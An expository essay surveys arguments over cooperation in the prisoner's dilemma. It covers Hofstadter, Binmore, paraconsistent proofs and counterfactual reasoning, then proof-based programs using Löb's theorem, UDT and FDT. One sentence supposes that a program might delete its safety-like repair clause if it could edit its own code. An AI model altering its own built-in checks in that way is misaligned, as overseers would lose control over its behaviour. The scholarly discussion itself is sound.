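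The theory has this gap in the choice between boxing and ballet, because one player at each venue isn't an equilibrium. It has the same gap in Sugden's game with the two keys, even though both players prefer the white one. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theory settles it in favour of defecting. The theory also settles Matching Pennies, but without giving an answer, because the game has no equilibrium without randomising and the theory rejects both moves.

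Kaneko and Nagashima, in *Game Logic and its Applications I*, had earlier proved a related result about whether a game is playable. Rationalizability, a less demanding approach, permits any move that is a best reply to some belief about the other player, provided that the belief allows only moves that pass the same test. It permits both boxing and ballet, but in the prisoner's dilemma it permits only defection. Hu and Kaneko (2026), in *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, trace the difference between this theory and Nash's to how a player inside the game makes predictions.

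### Can agents describe their own rationality?

Urai (2006), in *Social Recognition and Economic Equilibrium*, argues that agents can't fully describe their own rationality while remaining consistent. He represents a person's rationality by a formula that picks out the sentences she finds rationally acceptable. She accepts all the theorems of a basic set theory and whatever follows from sentences she accepts. Urai would also like her standard to be consistent, so that she never accepts both a sentence and its negation, and introspective, so that if she accepts a sentence, she accepts that she accepts it.

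He proves that the set theory can't prove that Ann's standard meets both demands. If it does meet them, Ann can't accept that it does. The proof follows that of Gödel's second theorem, with "Ann accepts" in place of "T proves". It uses a sentence that is true if and only if Ann doesn't accept it. If her standard meets both demands, she doesn't accept that sentence. But if she also accepted that her standard meets them, she could follow this reasoning and would accept the sentence after all.

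Urai's theorem limits what an agent can establish about her own standard of rationality. It doesn't support his stronger conclusion that nobody can define rationality as long as it has to be consistent. For example, provability in Peano arithmetic has an exact definition and is consistent. Peano arithmetic proves that provability is introspective, but can't prove that it is consistent. (Provability doesn't satisfy one of Urai's background assumptions, that Ann provably accepts whatever she accepts that she accepts, but the proof above doesn't use that assumption.)

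The theorem also doesn't determine which moves Ann finds acceptable. She can see from the payoff table that defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever Bob does. The theorem has more force against Hofstadter's requirement of common knowledge. Urai observes that if two people share a standard and this is common knowledge, each has to accept that the other accepts whatever he himself accepts. Since their standards are the same, this is introspection again. So Ann and Bob can't accept that their shared standard is consistent and also transparent in this way.

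Players may not need to claim that their shared reasoning is consistent. In Cubitt and Sugden's theory, everyone has reason to believe each conclusion of common reason, has reason to believe that the others do, and so on, but no player has to claim that common reason is consistent. Cubitt and Sugden prove its consistency from outside the game.

### Bob Wolf's "therefore"

The logician Bob Wolf denied that the game had a rational solution and inferred that nobody could predict the players' choices. He went on, "Therefore, I will choose D", and explained that no other choice would earn him as much. Hofstadter was indignant about the word "therefore" and asked how logic could force an answer on Wolf if his premise was that there was no logical answer. He never got a reply that satisfied him, and he didn't change Wolf's mind.

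Let T be the theory of play that Wolf reasons in, and suppose it contains Peano arithmetic. If "no rational solution" means that T proves neither that Wolf cooperates nor that he defects, then T can't include the dominance principle, because it would then prove that he defects, and to that extent Hofstadter's protest is fair.

Wolf might instead have been arguing *from* the silence: reason gives no verdict, so he falls back on D. But then he has to know that T is silent, and he can't learn this by reasoning in T:

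1. Suppose T proves that it doesn't prove "Wolf cooperates".
2. T also proves that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including "Wolf cooperates".
3. So T proves that it is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent.

The same argument works for any other sentence. If T is consistent, it never proves that there is a sentence it doesn't prove. So a player who reasons only in T and hasn't found an answer can't conclude that none exists. Chris Morgan made much the same leap as Wolf when he decided that there was "no way to deal with the paradoxes" in the game, but he flipped a coin instead of defecting.

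As a logician, Wolf could use a stronger theory T\*, which adds to T the axiom that T is consistent. If T's axioms about the game are those of the small theory of play, T\* can prove that T doesn't determine either player's move, by showing that all four outcomes are compatible with those axioms. But this result doesn't favour D over C. To derive D, T\* needs another axiom, such as "if T doesn't determine a player's move, that player defects".

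With this axiom, T\* proves that Wolf defects. It also proves that the other nineteen players defect, since the axiom applies to them and they can reason in T\* too. Everyone then gets $19. If the axiom had "cooperates" in place of "defects", T\* would be just as consistent and everyone would get $57. Either way, T\* gives an answer, so Wolf can no longer say the game has no rational solution. If T\* had also given no answer, nobody reasoning in it could have proved that it gave none.

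Wolf had a better argument in his last sentence. If he does better with D whatever the others do, it doesn't matter that he can't predict them. Perhaps he meant only that nobody could work out what the *others* would do, in which case "therefore" was a poor choice of word. But if dominance proves that a rational Wolf defects, it proves the same about every other rational player, so he can predict them. His two claims are consistent only if he trusts himself, but not the others, to follow the proof.

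When Hofstadter pressed him, Wolf invented another game, in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation. Wolf would push, even if he knew that the others were all logicians. Hofstadter thought Wolf expected some "flakiness" in people, and replied that Wolf himself would be the best example of it.

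Pushing isn't dominant in this game. Refraining pays more on average if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to refrain. Everyone pushing is an equilibrium, and so is everyone refraining. Cubitt and Sugden's players, who start without predictions, would never reach a recommendation for either. In the prisoner's dilemma, Wolf could defend D without guessing what anyone else would do, but here his choice depends on how far he trusts nineteen strangers to refrain.

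## Does knowing that both will choose alike contradict the case for defecting?

Wolf could have accepted Hofstadter's premise that rational players choose alike and still played D, because players who all defect also choose alike. Hofstadter gets from the premise to C by comparing the payoffs, which are 3 each if everyone cooperates and 1 each if everyone defects. Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, a post to an internet mailing list, objects that dominance rules out C for rational players before this comparison can be made. Only mutual defection is left, and it satisfies the premise too. Finney gave this objection less weight than the facts that Hofstadter failed to convince his own friends and that economists still had no use for the idea twenty years later.

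The order matters a great deal. If we strike out the unequal outcomes first, dominance has nothing left to work with, because both of its comparisons use one. The 5 in "5 against 3" comes from defecting against a cooperator, and the 0 in "1 against 0" comes from cooperating with a defector. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists two further arguments for D, and they fare no better:

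- Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But to test for an equilibrium, we have to let one player change her move while the other keeps his.
- Defecting guarantees at least 1, while cooperating might bring 0. But if only matching outcomes are possible, cooperating guarantees 3, so a cautious player should cooperate.

If the sameness premise is only a prediction about how the game will end, Ann can't use it to rule out the unequal outcomes before she compares her moves. She can be certain that she and Bob will match and still ask what she would get by moving differently from him, just as a driver who knows she will stay on the road still steers to avoid the ditch. To use the premise as Hofstadter does, Ann needs to assume that Bob would also have matched the move she doesn't make.

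### The fallacy of the twins

Binmore's *Game Theory* (2007) makes one of the strongest versions of the orthodox case for defecting. Under the theory of revealed preference, a payoff is a record of what somebody would choose, not an amount of pleasure or even of money. To fill in Ann's payoffs, we ask what she would do if she knew in advance that Bob had cooperated. If she would defect, we write a larger number for defecting. Then we ask the same question for the case where he had defected. In a prisoner's dilemma she defects both times, by definition, so she doesn't need to know Bob's move to know her best reply. Anyone who objects that Ann wouldn't exploit a Bob she knew to be cooperating is describing a different game.

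Binmore calls Hofstadter's kind of argument the fallacy of the twins. He objects that it has one player, Bob, copying the other, Ann, whichever move she picks. Bob is rational too, Binmore says, and "one of his two choices is irrational", so he won't make that choice even if Ann does. Binmore accepts the reasoning for genetically identical twins if the question is which inherited behaviour does most for their biological fitness, but he says that this would be a game with only one player. He also argues that making the match merely probable doesn't help, because any correlation means that Ann and Bob aren't choosing independently and so aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma.

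Binmore finds the same mistake at elections, when people tell themselves that their vote counts because 10,000 like-minded voters will do whatever they do. Those voters won't stay at home because you did. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that when his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved like that, he would silently reply that he wasn't everybody. He considers the analysis of the game trivial. In his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the argument the Symmetry Fallacy and attributes it to the psychologist Anatole Rapoport rather than to Hofstadter.

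The point about voters is right, but it refutes the view that one person's move changes other people's moves, which Hofstadter rejects as firmly as Binmore does. As for Bob's irrational choice, rational players can indeed match on only one move, but Hofstadter thinks D is the irrational one. To show that C is irrational, Binmore has to go back to dominance, so his criticism of the twins adds less to the dominance argument than it seems to.

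The appeal to revealed preference doesn't settle the matter either, because the payoffs record how Ann ranks the four outcomes but don't determine which outcomes she should compare. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, agrees that players should defect and finds dominance compelling, but he rejects Binmore's way of defending it. Neither player in the game chooses knowing the other's move. If we may consult the choices players would make in situations they don't face, we may also ask which they would choose if someone offered them mutual cooperation or mutual defection. They would choose mutual cooperation, and this is the same choice Hofstadter describes between $57 and $19.

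### A proof that rational players both take and give

So far, the sameness premise and the case for defecting have looked compatible. Daynes, Pagas and colleagues (2015), in *Paraconsistent games and the limits of rational self-interest*, argue that players who know they will choose alike can derive an outright contradiction. They use a version of the prisoner's dilemma called the Soros Game, after the financier George Soros, whose ideas they want to formalise. Each player tells a banker either "Give me $1" or "Give the other player $5":

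| | Bob gives | Bob takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Ann takes** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Taking leaves a player a dollar better off whatever the other does. Six of the nine axioms set out the rules: each player either takes or gives, nobody does both, the payoffs are those in the table, and so on. The other three cover rationality and knowledge:

- **Dominance.** If the players know that a choice is dominant for one of them, that player makes it.
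- **Maximising.** If the players know that one choice brings a player more than another, that player makes the better-paying choice.
- **Common knowledge.** The players know all the other axioms.

The maximising axiom needs spelling out, because everything turns on it. For Ann, with K for "the players know that" and an arrow for "if … then", it comes to this for any two permitted choices *x* and *z*:

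$$K\big[(\text{Ann plays } x \rightarrow \text{she gets } y)\ \text{and}\ (\text{Ann plays } z \rightarrow \text{she gets } w)\ \text{and}\ w < y\big] \rightarrow \text{Ann plays } x.$$

The players also know whatever follows from what they know. The proof then runs:

1. Taking is dominant for both players, by the payoffs.
2. The players know this, because they know the rules.
3. So both take, by the dominance axiom.
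4. They can follow this reasoning, so they know that both take.
5. So they know that they choose alike: Ann gives if and only if Bob gives.
6. So they know that if Ann gives, she gets $5, and that if she takes, she gets $1.
7. So Ann gives, by the maximising axiom.
8. Ann both takes and gives, which the rules forbid.

This looks like a formal version of the disagreement between Hofstadter and his critics. Dominance reasoning leads each player to defect, but the players then notice that they will choose alike, and this leads them to cooperate.

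People can play the game, so Daynes and colleagues change the logic rather than conclude that the game is impossible. They use the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest introduced in 1979. In this logic, a statement can be both true and false, and the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together yield "Q" no longer holds for the arrow above. The contradiction remains, but it no longer implies every other statement.

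Daynes and colleagues prove that every contradiction they can still derive involves what the players know, so nobody can derive, for example, that Ann both has and doesn't have $5 in her hand at the end. The proof uses a model with two situations. In the real one, both players take and get $1. In the other, which the players can't rule out, each of them both takes and gives. One can still derive that the players both know and don't know the same thing, and Daynes and colleagues think that this paralyses anyone who tries to decide by rational self-interest. They suggest that results like theirs may deal "a fatal blow to classical game theory". They propose replacing the dominance and maximising axioms with a moral one, by which each player does what is best for the other, given that the other does likewise. Both players then give, and Daynes and colleagues report no inconsistency.

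Priest, who commented on a draft, thought the proof instead shows that there can't be perfectly rational, self-interested players, just as there can't be a barber who shaves all and only the men who don't shave themselves. Such a barber would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

### Promises that cost nothing

Neither conclusion is necessary, because the proof goes wrong in line 6. The "if" in that line is the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. It also caused trouble for Bonanno's player with the three boxes. By line 4 the players know that Ann doesn't give, so they know "if Ann gives, she gets $5" regardless of what she would get by giving. They know "if Ann gives, she gets $6" for the same reason, although the table has no $6 payoff for a player who gives.

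In fact, we can leave out the match altogether:

1. The players know that Ann takes and gets $1, as before.
2. So they know that if Ann takes, she gets $1.
3. They also know that if Ann gives, she gets $6, because she doesn't give.
4. So Ann gives, by the maximising axiom.

This version does not use the premise that Ann and Bob choose alike. Daynes and colleagues attribute the contradiction to conflict combined with symmetry, and compare the players to two sentences, each stating that they are not both true. But the shorter proof also works in a prisoner's dilemma where the players have different payoffs.

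Self-interest doesn't cause the contradiction either. Daynes and colleagues don't write their moral axiom in symbols, but suppose we keep the dominance and maximising axioms and have each player maximise the *other's* payoff. Giving is now dominant, so both players give, and they know it. They therefore also know that "if Ann takes, Bob gets $6" is vacuously true, because Ann doesn't take. Since $6 is more than the $5 Bob gets from her giving, the maximising axiom implies that a perfectly unselfish Ann takes. The golden rule avoids this contradiction only if we write it in some other form.

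The maximising axiom also undermines Hofstadter's conclusion, as Bonanno's unrestricted rule did, because once the players know that Ann gives, they know that if she takes, she gets $6. The axiom fails for any player who knows what she will do and what she will get, unless she is getting the top payoff. Programs that reason about their own moves need careful design to avoid this problem.

Daynes and colleagues anticipate some of this. They accept that the material conditional doesn't capture the ordinary meaning of "if", but argue that the maximising axiom is true anyway. They say Ann would break it only if she took while knowing that she would either take and get the smaller amount, or give and get the larger one, and that no rational, self-interested player would do that. But a woman who is certain to take the bus home isn't irrational to do so, even though she knows that she will either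 take the bus, or walk and find $1,000 on the pavement. She knows this because the first half of the statement is enough to make it true.

Priest also objected to the material conditional. According to Daynes and colleagues, his formal description of the centipede game is consistent when he uses a stronger conditional, but becomes inconsistent if the conditional is material and one adds the obvious rule that nobody can take both $1 and $2 on the same move.

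But a stronger conditional doesn't remove the whole problem. Priest uses much the same argument in the prisoner's dilemma to derive a dilemma rather than a contradiction, in which a player rationally ought to do something and rationally ought not to do it. If Ann had a genuine reason to believe that Bob would give if she gave, the dominance and maximising axioms would require opposite choices.

### If Ann had moved differently

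We usually weigh our options using conditionals of the form "if I did this, that would happen". Philosophers call such a statement a counterfactual when its first part is false. In the theory that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if P were true, Q would be" holds if, of all the situations where P is true, Q is also true in those most like the actual one. On this theory, even if Ann never drops this vase, "if Ann dropped this vase, it would break" is true and "if Ann dropped this vase, it would turn into a pigeon" is false.

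Put counterfactuals into the maximising axiom, and Ann has to ask what would happen in the nearest situation in which she gives. It depends on what we hold fixed:

- If we hold Bob's move fixed, he still takes, and Ann would get nothing. Taking is better by both axioms, and the contradiction is gone.
- If we hold the match fixed, Bob gives too, and Ann would get $5. The two axioms now really do conflict, so we have to give one up.

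Logic alone can't tell us which of these situations is closer to the actual one. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difficulty with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because many of his friends are level-headed and afraid of heights, so it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that they all went mad at once. The father wanted him to hold the condition of the bridge fixed, but the son held his friends' good sense fixed instead.

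Bonanno then considers a player who reasons like this in the prisoner's dilemma: if I play C, the other will play C, and if I play D, the other will play D, so I will play C. By the usual definition, a choice is rational if no other choice would turn out better according to the person's own preferences and beliefs. What Ann should do therefore depends on what she thinks Bob would do in each case. With Hofstadter's payoffs and a definite belief about each case, there are four possibilities:

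| Ann believes that Bob would … | She expects from C | She expects from D | Rational move |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate either way | 3 | 5 | D |
| defect either way | 0 | 1 | D |
| make the same move as she does | 3 | 1 | C |
| make the opposite move | 0 | 5 | D |

If a player believes that the moves will match, cooperating is rational, and anyone who calls it irrational has to find fault with the belief. Bonanno points out that the definition of rationality requires only that a choice fit the person's beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken. When the radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the faithful would be taken up to heaven on May 21, 2011, some of his followers sold their homes to spread the word, which was rational given what they believed.

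A choice can be rational even if the belief behind it is false. Suppose somebody has swapped the labels on a hot tap and a cold one. If Ann wants hot water and turns the tap marked "hot", she gets cold water, but her choice wasn't irrational. Or suppose Bob is a computer that copies Ann's move. Cooperating would earn her 3, but if she believes he is an ordinary player who will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect. Bonanno also constructs the opposite case, in which Ann cooperates because she thinks Bob would defect if she did. In fact he would have cooperated anyway, so she could have had the highest payoff by defecting.

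### What is wrong with expecting a match?

Most game theorists rule out Ann's belief in a match with a condition that Bonanno states explicitly. Write *B*(*x*) for the set of moves that Ann thinks Bob may be making, on the supposition that she plays *x*. The condition is that

$$B(C) = B(D).$$

In words, what she thinks Bob may be doing shouldn't change when she supposes that she makes a different move. If she expects his move to match hers, *B*(C) contains only C and *B*(D) contains only D, which violates this condition. If she satisfies the condition, defecting gives her a higher payoff against every move she thinks possible, so she can't rationally cooperate.

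Game theorists often leave this condition unstated. Aumann's definition of rationality, for example, has it built in. Bonanno reports a theorem by Oliver Board (2006) that compares Aumann's definition with one based on what players believe would happen if they moved differently. The two definitions give the same verdicts if and only if the players believe that the others' moves wouldn't change.

The argument for the condition is that neither player sees the other's move before choosing, so neither can influence it. If Ann thinks that Bob would have defected had she defected, she seems to credit herself with a power over him that the rules exclude. Bonanno replies that moves can go together without either causing the other, and he gives three examples:

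- Quantum physics allows pairs of particles whose measurements match although neither influences the other. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green suggested in 1999 that two players' choices might be related in a similar way. Bonanno grants that this reading may be controversial.
- Wolfgang Spohn has proposed a "dependency equilibrium", in which the players believe that a common cause may lie behind both their decisions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one.
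- In games with three players, theorists happily let one player expect the other two to act alike. Aumann's example is a player who knows that the others went to the same business school but not what it taught them.

Bonanno concludes that Ann's belief may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational. His examples refute Binmore's claim that players whose moves are correlated can't be choosing independently, at least if "independently" means that neither affects the other. The business school graduates' moves are correlated for anyone who doesn't know what the school taught, even though neither graduate has to influence the other.

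But a common cause supports a weaker belief than the one Ann needs. If one graduate cuts her prices, we can infer that the other probably will too. It doesn't follow that he would have kept his prices up if she had, because the school had already taught him to cut them. The outside player only has to predict what the graduates will do, so the inference is all he needs. Ann also has to choose, so she needs to know whether the inference should guide her choice as well as her predictions.

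Bonanno leans towards judging a choice by the beliefs a player holds before she makes it. He cites Keith DeRose's view that people deliberate with plain conditionals, such as "if I leave the office at four, I won't be stuck in traffic", rather than counterfactuals, such as "if I had left at four". A plain conditional like this makes sense only while the decision is still open. Several philosophers have argued that someone who already knows what she will do can't deliberate about it, or in Isaac Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Bonanno's approach would also block the Soros Game proof, because in that proof Ann works out that she will take before she considers giving.

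Hofstadter's schoolgirl uses a plain conditional too. Before she does the division, she tells herself that if she gets 49, the boy in the other state will too. This is reasonable while she doesn't know the answer. Once she has worked out that the answer is 39, the counterfactual "if I had got 49, he would have got 49" is probably false, because she would have made a mistake and he would still have got 39.

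Suppose Ann reasons her way to C, as Hofstadter wants. While she was still deciding, she could believe that Bob would reach whatever answer she did. Now she thinks that C is the correct answer and that Bob, being rational, has found it too. If she defected, she would be departing from reason, and she has no grounds for thinking that Bob would do the same. She would therefore expect to get 5 instead of 3. Like a player in the Platonia dilemma who has rolled badly, she can stick to her decision only if she refuses to reconsider it.

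## Can two reasoners prove that they will choose alike?

It is hard to say what could make a person refuse to reconsider. A computer program is easier to analyze because it only does what its code specifies. Suppose both players are programs that can read both source codes, and each acts on what it can prove about the pair in Peano arithmetic (PA). The sameness premise is then a sentence of arithmetic, and we can work out whether the players will find a proof of it.

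### A program that looks for a match

*AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a program that checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that both players make the same move, and defects otherwise. We call such a program a matcher.

One commenter had proposed a simpler rule, "cooperate if and only if we make the same move". Nobody can follow that rule against a program that always defects, because defecting makes the moves match, which requires you to cooperate, and cooperating makes them differ, which requires you to defect. A matcher doesn't have this problem, because two moves can match without anyone having a proof that they do.

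Two matchers look as if they should get stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about what the other will do. Löb's theorem gets them moving. Let *M* be the sentence "the two players make the same move", and ignore the length limit for the moment:

1. Suppose PA proves *M*. Then the first matcher finds a proof of *M* and cooperates.
2. The second matcher finds one too, and cooperates.
3. So they make the same move, and *M* is true.
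4. PA can follow lines 1 to 3, since they only describe what the two programs do. So PA proves □*M* → *M*.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *M*.
6. So both matchers find a proof and cooperate.

The programs don't have to be copies of each other. One could be a thousand times longer than the other and check proofs in a different order. Slepnev even lets them use different proof systems.

The length limit makes line 5 harder, because the proof of *M* may be too long for a matcher to reach. Slepnev had only a rough argument that it would fit. He guessed at a length of about 10,000, which means trying about 2<sup>10,000</sup> candidates. A commenter estimated that a home computer could manage a limit of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe about 500. Andrew Critch has since proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, but how long the search has to be is still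 an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026).

The matchers' cooperation does not depend on the payoffs, which appear nowhere in the proof. If we rewrote the program to defect when it finds a proof of *M* and to cooperate otherwise, the same six lines would show that both players defect.

A matcher defects against a program that always defects. Slepnev argues that if it cooperated, its proof system would have proved a falsehood, namely that the two moves match. A critic objected that the matcher could discover this argument for itself. It would then have proved that it defects, and hence that the moves match, so it would cooperate and get 0. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because the argument assumes that the matcher's proof system is reliable, and the matcher can't prove that.

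### A program that looks for the best payoff

Hofstadter's player cooperates because 3 is more than 1, so a better model of her would compare payoffs. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds such a program from an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that has the best results on the assumption that its algorithm always follows it.) For each move *x*, the program looks for a payoff *u* such that PA proves

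$$\text{I play } x \rightarrow \text{my payoff is } u.$$

The program then makes the move with the highest *u*. If it can't find a payoff for one of its moves, it gives up without making any move. The program needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given search will ever end. The oracle allows it to check whether a proof exists without setting an arbitrary length limit, but nobody could actually run such a program.

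The arrow is the material conditional, so a proof that the program doesn't play *x* would also prove that playing *x* pays anything you like. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows how much damage this can do, even to a program that only has to choose between $5 and $10:

1. Suppose PA proves that the program takes the $5.
2. Then PA proves that it doesn't take the $10, and therefore that "if it takes the $10, it gets $0".
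3. If the program comes across this proof before it finds the sensible one, it compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. PA can follow this, so it proves "if PA proves that the program takes the $5, then it takes the $5".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the program takes the $5.

So the program takes the $5 without having proved anything false. Line 3 of the argument works only if enough information about the search order is available in PA. Without that information, the derivation can't always work, because if it did, an equally good derivation would prove that the program takes the $10.

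Nesov's repair is a clause that runs before everything else. If PA proves that the program doesn't make a certain move, the program immediately makes that move. Nesov phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and it became known as "playing chicken with the universe".

If PA is sound, the clause never takes effect. If PA proved that the program doesn't take the $5, the program would take the $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA never proves that the program avoids a move, and it can't use such a proof to derive an empty conditional. PA also can't prove two different payoffs for the same move, because that would imply that the program doesn't make that move.

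Benson-Tilsen asked whether a less drastic repair would work for a simple class of programs, which try out the possible payoffs for each move in a known order and stop at the first one they can prove. Such a program is guaranteed to choose the best move only if it starts every search with a payoff at least as high as any it could get. This is the repair clause in another form. If PA proved that the program doesn't take the $5, the program would immediately find a proof that taking the $5 yields that high payoff, and it would make a move that PA had proved it doesn't make. Benson-Tilsen still finds the clause unsatisfying, because the program seems to undermine its self-knowledge and might delete the clause if it could edit its code.

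### Two copies

Slepnev works through Newcomb's problem in detail and points out that the proof carries over to a prisoner's dilemma between identical players. With Hofstadter's payoffs, it goes like this:

1. Both players run the same code on the same payoff table, so PA proves that they make the same move.
2. So PA proves "if I cooperate, I get 3" and "if I defect, I get 1".
3. PA proves no other payoff for either move. If it also proved "if I cooperate, I get 0", it would follow that the program doesn't cooperate. The repair clause would then make it cooperate, and PA would be unsound.
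4. So the program compares 3 with 1 and cooperates, and its copy does the same.

Line 1 uses nothing about rationality. It is the trivial kind of sameness that two calculators of the same model have.

Although both copies cooperate, PA can't prove that they do. A proof that the program cooperates would also prove that it doesn't defect, and the repair clause would then make it defect. PA is therefore not decisive about this game, yet the players still make matching moves. An observer who trusts PA can predict both moves, but the players can't, at least not by proofs in PA. Unlike Ann, who lost her reason to cooperate once she had worked out that she would, the program never reaches the conclusion that it will cooperate.

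None of this will persuade someone who accepts the dominance argument, because Slepnev's program compares whatever conditionals it can prove, including "if I defect, my copy defects."

### An opponent that wants proof

Now let the maximiser play a different program. In the discussion below Slepnev's post, a commenter suggested an opponent that cooperates only if both players make the same move. Slepnev took this to mean that it cooperates only if PA *proves* that they do, which makes it a matcher without a length limit. Two matchers cooperate with each other, and so do two maximisers with identical code. He argued that a maximiser and a matcher don't:

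1. PA can't prove that it is consistent.
2. So, like Wolf's theory of play, PA can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable. In particular, it can't prove that "the maximiser doesn't cooperate" is unprovable.
3. So PA can't rule out that the maximiser's repair clause fires.
4. So PA can't prove that the two players make the same move.
5. So the matcher defects, but PA can't prove that it does.
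6. So the maximiser can't find proofs that the matcher defects whichever move it makes.
7. It also can't find a full set of proofs in which one of its moves brings cooperation. It would make that move, and the matcher would have to cooperate, contrary to line 5.
8. So the maximiser's search fails, and it breaks down.

Slepnev asked readers to check this, and a commenter called Douglas soon pointed out that line 4 doesn't follow from line 3. PA also can't rule out that the clause fires when two copies of the maximiser play each other, yet it easily proves that the copies match. Douglas also questioned the step from line 5 to line 6, since the maximiser can break down as well as cooperate or defect. Slepnev agreed on both points and withdrew the argument.

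His conclusion is still right, at least for the two programs exactly as described, and the argument can be repaired by working out what each program would do if the clause fired. Suppose the maximiser's clause tests defection first, and let PA′ be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA′ is consistent even though this axiom is false.

1. An inconsistent PA proves everything, including that the players match. So PA′ proves that the matcher cooperates.
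2. It would also prove that the maximiser doesn't defect, which fires the clause. So PA′ proves that the maximiser defects and gets 5.
3. If PA proved that the players match, PA′ would prove it too and would contradict itself. So PA doesn't prove it, and the matcher defects.
4. For the same reason, PA can't prove "if the maximiser defects, it gets *u*" for any *u* except 5.
5. If the maximiser found a payoff for each of its moves, it would therefore compare 5 for defecting with at most 3 for cooperating, and it would defect. But the matcher defects too, so the maximiser would get 1, and PA would have proved a falsehood.
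6. So if PA is sound, the maximiser doesn't find a payoff for each move, and it breaks down.

If the clause tests cooperation first, PA′ proves that both players cooperate, and line 2 fails. We then need a different false axiom, that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. With this axiom, the maximiser again defects against a cooperating matcher, and the rest of the proof is the same.

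The corrected proof also shows why copies choose alike. Even if PA were inconsistent, which PA can't rule out, both copies would run the same test first and so make the same move.

The two players fail to match here because the maximiser doesn't move at all. Suppose we change the maximiser so that it defects when its search fails. The matcher still defects, only because PA can't prove that the players match. But the maximiser now defects too, so they do match, and each gets 1. If the maximiser cooperated when its search failed, it would get 0.

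An outsider who is nearly certain that PA is sound can be nearly certain that these two programs both defect. The matcher cannot act on near certainty, because it only checks whether it can find a proof. Levine makes this point about proof-based programs in general and mentions logical induction as an alternative, which lets a reasoner assign something like a probability to a sentence it has neither proved nor disproved, and revise that number as more proofs become available.

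The repair clause can also make a program that plays alone choose badly. Suppose one box contains $5. A second box is empty if PA proves that the program doesn't take it, and otherwise contains $10. PA doesn't prove this, so the second box contains $10. But PA can allow for the program taking that box only through the repair clause, which applies only when the box is empty. A Löb argument then shows that PA proves "if I take the second box, I get $0", so the program takes the $5. The clause prevents proofs of arbitrary payoffs, but the payoff that PA does prove for a move may come from a case that could never occur.

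### Nearly the same program

A small difference between two maximisers can be enough to stop them cooperating. Suppose they are identical except that the first one's repair clause tests defection before cooperation, and the second one's tests cooperation before defection. This difference matters even though, if PA is sound, neither clause ever fires.

But if PA were inconsistent, the first program would defect and the second would cooperate. PA can't prove its own consistency, so the only payoff it could prove for the first program's defecting is 5, and the only one it could prove for the second program's cooperating is 0. If the first program found a payoff for each of its moves, it would defect to get 5. But the second program will never cooperate for a payoff of 0 when defecting yields at least 1, so the first program wouldn't get 5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The first program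 therefore breaks down. A slightly longer argument shows that the second program does too, whereas exact copies would have received 3 each.

Slepnev claimed his result only for identical players and wrote that he had no good solution for other cases. The discussion below his post rates non-identical programs as moderately difficult and unequal payoffs as much harder. Players with different payoffs have different inputs, so they can't infer from running the same code that they will choose alike.

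Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion without formal proofs. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its own algorithm wherever that algorithm is running. Two agents who follow FDT perfectly run the same algorithm, so each should cooperate. Real agents have limited time and computing power, so they can only approximate FDT. No two are likely to take the same shortcuts, which makes their approximations different algorithms. If one agent's choice doesn't settle the other's, defecting dominates. Kollin compares this to copies who count as one agent only while physically identical, and who stop cooperating if their rooms are painted slightly different colours.

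Kollin considers the reply that agents might follow the theory exactly in simple cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. But the agents would have to draw the line between simple and hard in exactly the same place, which Kollin thinks very unlikely. Kollin proposes instead that each agent treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, even if that evidence is inconclusive.

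The argument goes slightly too far in assuming that any difference between two algorithms prevents a proof that they will choose alike. Slepnev's matchers can differ in nearly every line and still prove that they will match. The two nearly identical maximisers fail because they would act differently in a case that PA can't exclude. A difference such as a variable's name wouldn't prevent the proof if PA could prove that it changed nothing in that case.

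### Provably opposite moves

More recently, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study non-identical programs that search for proofs up to a length limit and ignore the payoffs instead of maximising them. They prove that two such programs always make opposite moves against each other if they share a proof system, a length limit and the whole structure of their code, but with C and D swapped throughout.

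The proof resembles the one for swapping Ann's and Bob's names, except that it swaps the moves. The proof system is PA with two extra symbols, C and D, for the moves, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols in every line of a proof gives another proof of the same length. So whenever one program's search succeeds, the same search with C and D exchanged also succeeds. Exchanging C and D in both programs therefore exchanges C and D in what they play. When a program plays against its mirror image, the copy of itself with C and D exchanged, this exchange only gives each player the other's program. So if one of them cooperates, the other must defect.

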